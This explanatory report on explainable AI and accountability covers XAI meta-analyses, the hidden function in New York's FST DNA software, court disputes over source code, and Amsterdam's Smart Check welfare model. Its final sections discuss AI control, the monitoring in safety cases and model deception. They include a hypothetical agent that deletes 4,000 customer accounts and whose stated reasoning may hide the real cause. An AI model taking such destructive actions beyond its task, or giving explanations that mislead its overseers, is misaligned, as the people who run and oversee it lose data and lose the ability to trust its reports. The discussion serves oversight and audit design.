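People rarely need to predict a model's output in their work, so many experiments measure whether they make correct decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 such studies in a meta-analysis. All involved choosing between categories, and most used post hoc explanations of complex models, so the results apply more to methods such as SHAP than to points scores.

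People given AI advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given AI advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people given advice alone got 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding an explanation would raise that to about 70.9%.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting.

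| Risk of bias | Gain from adding an explanation to AI advice (standard deviations) |
|---|---:|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the output, had an estimated effect of −0.02. But the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which people given counterfactual explanations reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction than those given two other kinds. People can evidently feel that they understand more without making correspondingly better decisions.

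Results with doctors are also mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% when it came with explanations, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. With explanations, 34 doctors did better, 22 did the same and 20 did worse. In a test described in the imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI advice and 88.5% with advice and a saliency map, but the gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* includes 13 studies of how explanations affect clinical performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse.

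Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary prose, which might suit doctors better than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested such explanations with 101 radiologists and GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Some radiologists saw only the model's diagnosis, some saw its five most likely diagnoses, and some saw a chain of thought. Those who saw the chain of thought were the most accurate. The explanation didn't have to reflect how the model reached its diagnosis to help them, because a radiologist can check claims about a shadow against the scan.

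### Agreement can look like better judgment

People can make better decisions without getting better at spotting errors. This could happen if, for example, an AI were right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an explanation simply made users more willing to accept whatever the AI said.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct advice that the user accepts | 56 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
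| Wrong advice that the user rejects | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 66 | 72 |

The user makes six more correct decisions but catches two fewer errors. An instruction to trust the system would have had the same effect. A hospital that cared only about average accuracy might accept this. But if the law requires a doctor or official to review each decision, the purpose is presumably to catch errors, and the review has become less useful for that.

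*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for a related danger, that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can create undeserved trust. But the review of AI-assisted medicine found two studies in which explanations lowered doctors' trust in wrong advice, presumably because the reasons looked bad. Whether readers notice an error probably depends on whether they can check the explanation against something they already know. Studies should therefore report separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because overall accuracy hides the difference.

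Other information may matter more than the explanation. Cau and Spano compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model, for loan approvals and job applications. In both tasks, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor they found. A lender might help its loan officers more by marking the scores the AI is unsure about than by adding an explanatory chart to every score.

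### Whether trained auditors would do better

One objection is that these participants had little practice and little at stake. The first group pricing flats practised on ten of them and were paid a fixed \$2.50. Bell's participants spent about nine or ten minutes on the whole survey. A trained auditor may have weeks to examine a model, can run it thousands of times, and looks for faults in it instead of judging one case after another.

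The objection is a good one for auditors, and the flats experiments support it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their traps by reading the model's weights, which made it easy to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been much harder with a black box. The weights helped experts predict where the model would fail, even though they seem to have distracted people pricing a flat. Doctors reading the pneumonia model could similarly notice its strange treatment of asthma.

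Training and better design can also help ordinary users. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* trained people to use trees that identify suspected cancer, then used the results to build a program that predicts how well people will understand a given tree. Choosing trees with this program improved understanding and classification in a further test on Crohn's disease. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts in a field could hand each prediction to an AI or make it themselves. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, and delegated more often and more effectively. This benefit doesn't depend on catching the AI's error in a particular case.

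The objection is weaker for people who use a model in their daily work. The dermatologists and neurosurgeons were professionals, and explanations still helped them only a little or not measurably. A caseworker with forty files to finish also resembles someone pricing a series of flats more than an auditor. Data Responsibly's *Principles for Making Transparent Algorithmic Systems* describes staff at a public employment service who said they rarely used their system's output or explanations but wanted to keep the system as a possible backup for their own judgment. Staff valued the explanations, but that is not evidence that the explanations changed any decisions.

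To test directly whether readable models help auditors, researchers would plant the same faults in a readable model and an equally accurate opaque one, give each to trained auditors for the same amount of time, and count the faults they found and their false alarms. None of these experiments did that, and none tested judges. The case for giving auditors readable models therefore rests on examples such as the bathrooms and the asthma patients, which are persuasive but don't show how often an auditor would miss such a fault.

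## What courts, investigators and auditors have relied on

Unlike experiments, records of real cases can show how people find faults in systems already in use. In New York, experts found an undisclosed function in the city's DNA software by reading its source code. In Amsterdam, officials found bias in a readable welfare model by comparing its mistakes across groups of people. Courts disagree about whether defendants may see the code of the tools used against them. New laws on the most powerful AI models, whose code would explain little, rely mainly on documents, tests and incident reports.

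### The hidden function in New York's DNA software

A gun that the police find may carry DNA from several people. In 2011, New York City's medical examiner began using a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to estimate whether a suspect's DNA was in such a mixture. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the office used it in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years.

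FST compares two hypotheses, that the suspect contributed to the mixture ($H_p$) and that he didn't ($H_d$). Its result is the likelihood ratio

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(E \mid H_p)}{\Pr(E \mid H_d)}$$

where $E$ is the DNA data. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect, and a ratio below 1 counts in his favour. The program calculates a ratio for each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies them together. Suppose three loci give ratios of 10, 5 and 0.1 (the numbers are invented). The product is 5, which the office called "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis. If the program drops the third locus, the product rises to 50, or "moderate" support, and the suspect loses the only part of the evidence that helped him.

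FST contained a function that could do this. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar et al., 2019) explains that the function dropped a locus if the gene variants found there in the sample made up at least 97% of all variants in any of four population groups. Such a locus is weak evidence against most people, because most people have those variants, but it can help a suspect whose variants are rare and missing from the sample.

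ProPublica reports that a state commission had approved FST after its DNA experts recommended the program in 2010 without seeing the code. Soon after the office started using FST, staff found a mathematical problem, took the program offline and rewrote parts of it. Matthews and colleagues trace the data-dropping function to these changes. The office ran a "performance check" on the new version but didn't repeat the full validation study or inform the commission. An official from the office later argued that it didn't have to, because the change hadn't affected the methodology.

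For years the office refused to let defence experts review the program, even under a protective order. That ended with Kevin Johnson's case. He was charged with possessing two guns that police found in his ex-girlfriend's flat. FST gave a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni held that the code was relevant at least to a pretrial hearing on the expert evidence, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. Defence experts read the code and found the function. Johnson pleaded guilty, and in October 2017 Caproni allowed the code to be published.

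Matthews and colleagues then measured the function's effect by running FST with and without it on 439 mixtures from the office's own validation study, whose true contributors were known. The function dropped data from 104 of the mixtures (24%). They also compared 40 of these 104 with 700 people who had not contributed to them.

| Effect of switching the function on | People who had contributed | People who had not |
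|---|---:|---:|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Result moved to a different category, such as "limited" to "moderate" | 36 | 115 |
| Result moved from the correct side of 1 to the wrong side | 3 | 4 |
| Result moved from the wrong side of 1 to the correct side | 1 | 5 |

The effect was small overall but large in borderline cases. Among non-contributors whose ratio was between 0.001 and 1,000 in at least one version, 39% of results changed category. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) quotes a description of the flaw as tending to overestimate the likelihood of guilt, but the test doesn't clearly support that. FST wrongly linked 23 non-contributors to a mixture with the function on and 23 with it off, though they weren't all the same people. Someone could therefore be wrongly linked to a crime by only the modified version, and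 would have had no way of finding out.

Reading the code revealed the function, and rerunning the program showed how much it affected the results. People wrote FST's rules, so the obstacle was secrecy rather than complexity. The office could also have caught the problem itself by repeating its validation study on the new version.

Garrett and Rudin write that concerns about FST's accuracy came to light after the judge's order and that the office later stopped using it. The timing is consistent with their account, because the office phased FST out at the start of 2017, a few months after the experts gained access. But the office stands by FST and says it changed programs because of new FBI standards. Challenges to the program could also succeed without access to its code. In 2014, before any defence expert had seen the code, a state judge, Mark Dwyer, excluded FST results from two cases.

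In 2019 another New York judge ruled that relying on FST had been an error. He noted that the estimated chance of a wrong conclusion exceeded 50% when a sample contained DNA from four or more people, according to Garrett and Rudin. Nobody can be sure how many people have handled a gun, but the office had validated FST only for mixtures from two or three people.

### Courts that accepted undisclosed tools

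In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on a secret score, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a defendant's COMPAS score although its developer would not disclose how it was calculated. The court required that judges receive a written warning about the score's limits. It also reasoned that Loomis could check the answers recorded for him. That would let him correct a typing mistake, but not challenge how much an answer counted toward the score.

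New York's highest court took a similar view of DNA software in *People v Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022), upholding a murder conviction that rested partly on TrueAllele, a commercial program that interprets DNA mixtures. The state police laboratory could use only 4 of 15 loci from the back of the victim's shirt collar, and calculated that an unrelated person had a 1 in 1,088 chance of being included as a possible contributor. TrueAllele used weaker signals that the laboratory had ignored, and gave a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion.

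Wakefield's lawyers had about 1,500 pages of documents but wanted TrueAllele's source code and the assumptions built into it. The court held that it didn't need the code to decide whether scientists accepted the program. About 25 validation studies had tested TrueAllele, including on samples whose contributors were known, and the state's forensic science commission had approved it. The court also rejected the argument that the code was a witness whom Wakefield had a right to confront, since nobody can cross-examine a program. His lawyers had been able to question the developer instead.

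Judge Jenny Rivera disagreed with the majority about the code. She pointed out that TrueAllele's developer had conducted or taken part in all the studies submitted as evidence. The majority replied that laboratories had also done independent studies, and that the developer's involvement didn't invalidate the results. Rivera still voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. The defence's own expert agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord used to strangle the victim. The case therefore provides no evidence that TrueAllele was wrong.

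The majority reasonably argued that tests on known samples are better evidence of accuracy than source code. An expert could read all 170,000 lines of TrueAllele's code without learning how often it makes mistakes. But a validation study covers only the version tested, and FST changed after its study. TrueAllele's developer testified that his program had gone through 25 versions and that his company had not tried to keep the old ones. Without them, nobody could run a before-and-after comparison like the one by Matthews and colleagues.

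The court also seems to have misread the output when it wrote that Wakefield was 170 quintillion times more likely than an unrelated person to be a contributor. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the DNA data are under one hypothesis than under the other. The probability that Wakefield contributed also depends on the rest of the evidence. The difference hardly mattered here because the ratio was so large, but it could matter a lot with a ratio of 156, the figure for one of Johnson's guns.

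### Courts that ordered disclosure

The New Jersey Appellate Division reached the opposite result about TrueAllele a year before *Wakefield*. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), it let an independent defence expert examine the code before the hearing on whether to admit the DNA evidence. The Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) describes the decision as a win for due process, though the clinic had filed a brief supporting the defence.

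Courts that protected TrueAllele's code had often relied on *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling. The court in *Foley* accepted that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code and that the company couldn't sell the program if its code were freely available. The New Jersey judges found the first point unsound. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code* reports that the judges called the later rulings built on *Foley* a "house of cards". They weighed the company's trade secrets against Pickett's need for the code and decided in his favour. Their opinion, quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, cites examples of faulty software as a reason for independent review.

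The two states' rulings conflict less than they appear to. Pickett's lawyers had shown a specific need for the code, while the New York court faulted Wakefield's lawyers for never filing a motion that did so. A defendant's access may therefore depend on how well his lawyer argues for it and whether he can pay an expert. The form of access also matters. Experts found the function in FST by reading the code, but other researchers needed a working copy to measure the function's effect. According to The Markup, defence experts examining TrueAllele could at first only take notes with pen and paper, and later won an electronic copy that they could run.

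Facial recognition is a harder case because current programs use neural networks. In New Jersey, investigators used such a program to find a photograph of Francisco Arteaga, which helped them identify him and charge him with robbery. The trial judge refused his request for information about the program, but the appeals court reversed that decision (Mawla, 2023). According to Duke Law, the information at issue included the program's identity, design, specifications and operation, and the database that investigators had searched. Bloomberg Law's *Suspect Nabbed by Facial Recognition Wins Right to Inspect Tech* reports that the state also had to hand over source code. Arteaga spent nearly four years in jail before trial while he fought for this information.

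Source code would probably have helped Arteaga less than it helped in the FST case, because a network's behaviour depends mostly on its learned parameters. Without interpreting the network, his lawyers could do more with the error rate for photographs of similar quality, the size of the database and the other faces the program had ranked highly. If his face had ranked only slightly above several others, a jury might give the match much less weight.

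In January 2025, the New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) applied the Arteaga ruling to Tybear Miles, whom the state had charged with murder after using facial recognition. The state's Supreme Court then considered how much prosecutors must disclose. Fasciale (2026), who had also written the *Pickett* opinion, delivered the court's unanimous decision in *State v. Tybear Miles* in June 2026. That decision now takes precedence over the Arteaga ruling.

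### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam chose a readable model, Smart Check, to score welfare applications and flag those that an investigator should examine. The city gave journalists the model's code and documents on request, whereas defendants in the DNA cases had to fight for access to the tool. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, part of an investigation published in 2025, confirms that Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which looks up each input's contribution in a table and adds the contributions together. It used 15 inputs and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes, but a flag didn't mean refusal.

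The inputs did not include an applicant's gender or ethnic background, but the designers knew that other inputs could act as proxies for these. They therefore tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published four measures of how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch citizens.

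| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the city's caseworkers.

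The city then retrained the model. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, the city gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among those who hadn't. This nearly closed the gap between the two nationality groups on the test data, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

A more accurate model can reduce bias by several measures at once, even if the groups differ in how many people deserve investigation. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in claiming that, with such a difference, reducing bias by one measure will invariably increase it by another. Based on the published figures, about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation. A model that made no mistakes would flag exactly those people, so it would close all the gaps in wrongful flags and narrow the gap in total flags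 from 18 percentage points to 13. The measures do conflict for models that make mistakes, as Smart Check did.

From June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model was supposed to reduce investigations and make each more likely to find a problem. Instead, investigations increased and their success rate barely changed. The city ended the project in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that a council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the project when the city consulted it.

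The model probably flagged too many people for investigation because more than half of the applications in its training data were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A cut-off suited to the training data would be too low in practice, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports doesn't identify a cause. The people who applied in those three months may have differed from those in the earlier data. The model's 15 tables show how many points each answer adds, but not how many women or Dutch citizens among future applicants will give that answer.

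A reader also could not tell whether the labels were fair. They came from past investigations, and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been more willing to label foreigners as suspicious, a table might show that some habit common among foreigners raised the risk, but it would look the same if people with that habit really did submit more incorrect applications. Doctors knew enough to distrust the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, but there may be no comparable knowledge about welfare applicants.

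A readable model was therefore not enough, but the case doesn't show that readability was useless. Nobody ran an opaque model alongside Smart Check for comparison, and an opaque model might have done worse. The explainable model also gave the city a chance to see which inputs might be proxies. But follow-up investigations combined with data on applicants' nationality and gender revealed the bias, and the city could have used the same method on a neural network.

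Public documents were less informative. The entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed the number of data points Smart Check used, 15, and included the results of a bias analysis among the pilot's advantages. It contained no warning that the bias would return. The city deserves credit for releasing several versions of the model and data on its results, as the Pulitzer Center reports. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

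One weakness of the journalists' audit was that they had to trust the city to run their tests. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it sent back only totals. The journalists saw no sign of tampering, but the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An official auditor with legal access to the records wouldn't have to trust the city to run the tests.

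### What developers of the largest models must disclose

Reading source code reveals much less about a large language model than it did about FST, so outsiders depend more on what the developer discloses.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The indicators cover how a company builds its model (including data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers also changed some indicators and added companies, so greater secrecy may explain only part of the fall. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

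The index is most useful for showing what a whole industry withholds. Developers were especially secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. A high score doesn't mean anyone understands the model or has verified what the company published.

Several recent laws require some of this disclosure:

- The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. It asks these developers to give the EU's AI Office a report justifying each release and, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators.
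- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

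None of these laws requires a developer to show that a person can follow the model's steps. California requires developers to say how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

These duties give regulators something to hold a company to. If a developer publishes a promise to test each new model for a certain danger, a regulator can later ask for the results. But the developer usually decides first whether an event is serious enough to report. The New York medical examiner's office made such a decision when it concluded that its change to FST didn't need the commission's approval. A rule requiring developers to report every substantial change, with test results from before and after, would leave less to their judgment.

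### Tests, audits, logs and safety cases

Documents are one of several kinds of evidence that don't require a model's internals to be interpretable. They differ in what they can and cannot establish.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | What the developer says it built, tested and promised | False statements, and faults the developer doesn't know about |
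| Behavioural tests | How often the system fails on cases like those tested | Rare triggers, later changes, and new kinds of users |
| Outside audits | Whether someone independent gets the same results | Whatever the auditor has no access to or doesn't look for |
| Logs | What the system did, in what order and on whose instructions | Why the model chose an action |
| Safety case | Whether the evidence adds up to a reason for releasing the system | Dangers that nobody thought to include |

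A tester who can change one thing at a time can find some causes of a system's behaviour without understanding the whole system. Matthews and colleagues identified what caused the changes in FST's results by switching off one function and rerunning the program. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that standard evaluations can detect failures but can't explain where they come from. That is broadly true when testers can only submit inputs and read outputs.

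Orgad and colleagues also concede that their field has had little practical effect so far. Most of its methods need direct access to a model's parameters, which the owners of many leading models keep private. Simpler techniques, such as changing the model's instructions, often control its behaviour better than methods based on its internals. A regulator who wants to use interpretability in an audit would therefore need a legal right of access and evidence that the method finds problems that ordinary tests miss.

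Logs are particularly useful for AI agents, which can take hundreds of actions between an instruction and a result. Suppose an agent that was asked to tidy a company's records deletes 4,000 customer accounts. The log of its actions shows which command deleted them, and its messages show whether a person or another agent asked for the deletion. In its written reasoning, the agent might have explained that it took the accounts for duplicates. The log and messages are strong evidence if the agent couldn't alter them. The written reasoning is only a lead, because it can leave out what actually caused an action. An investigator could test the explanation by restoring the records, making the accounts look less alike and running the task again several times. If the agent still deleted them, the stated reason would look doubtful.

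A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long asked for them. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments an AI developer could make. It could argue that its model cannot cause a disaster, that controls such as monitoring would stop the model if it tried, or that the model can be trusted not to try even though it could.

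The first two arguments need little knowledge of the model's internals. A developer can support them with difficult tests and with exercises in which experts try to get past the controls. The argument from incapability weakens as models improve, and it fails if the tests didn't reveal everything the model could do. Controls may fail in situations the exercises didn't cover.

Readable internals would help most with the third argument. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone can credibly claim a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. But current methods can't reliably show that a mechanism is absent, so a developer who relied on them for that claim would have a weak case. For now, a regulator should be wary of any safety case that depends on the model's good intentions, and ask whether the controls would still be adequate if that part of the argument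 were wrong.
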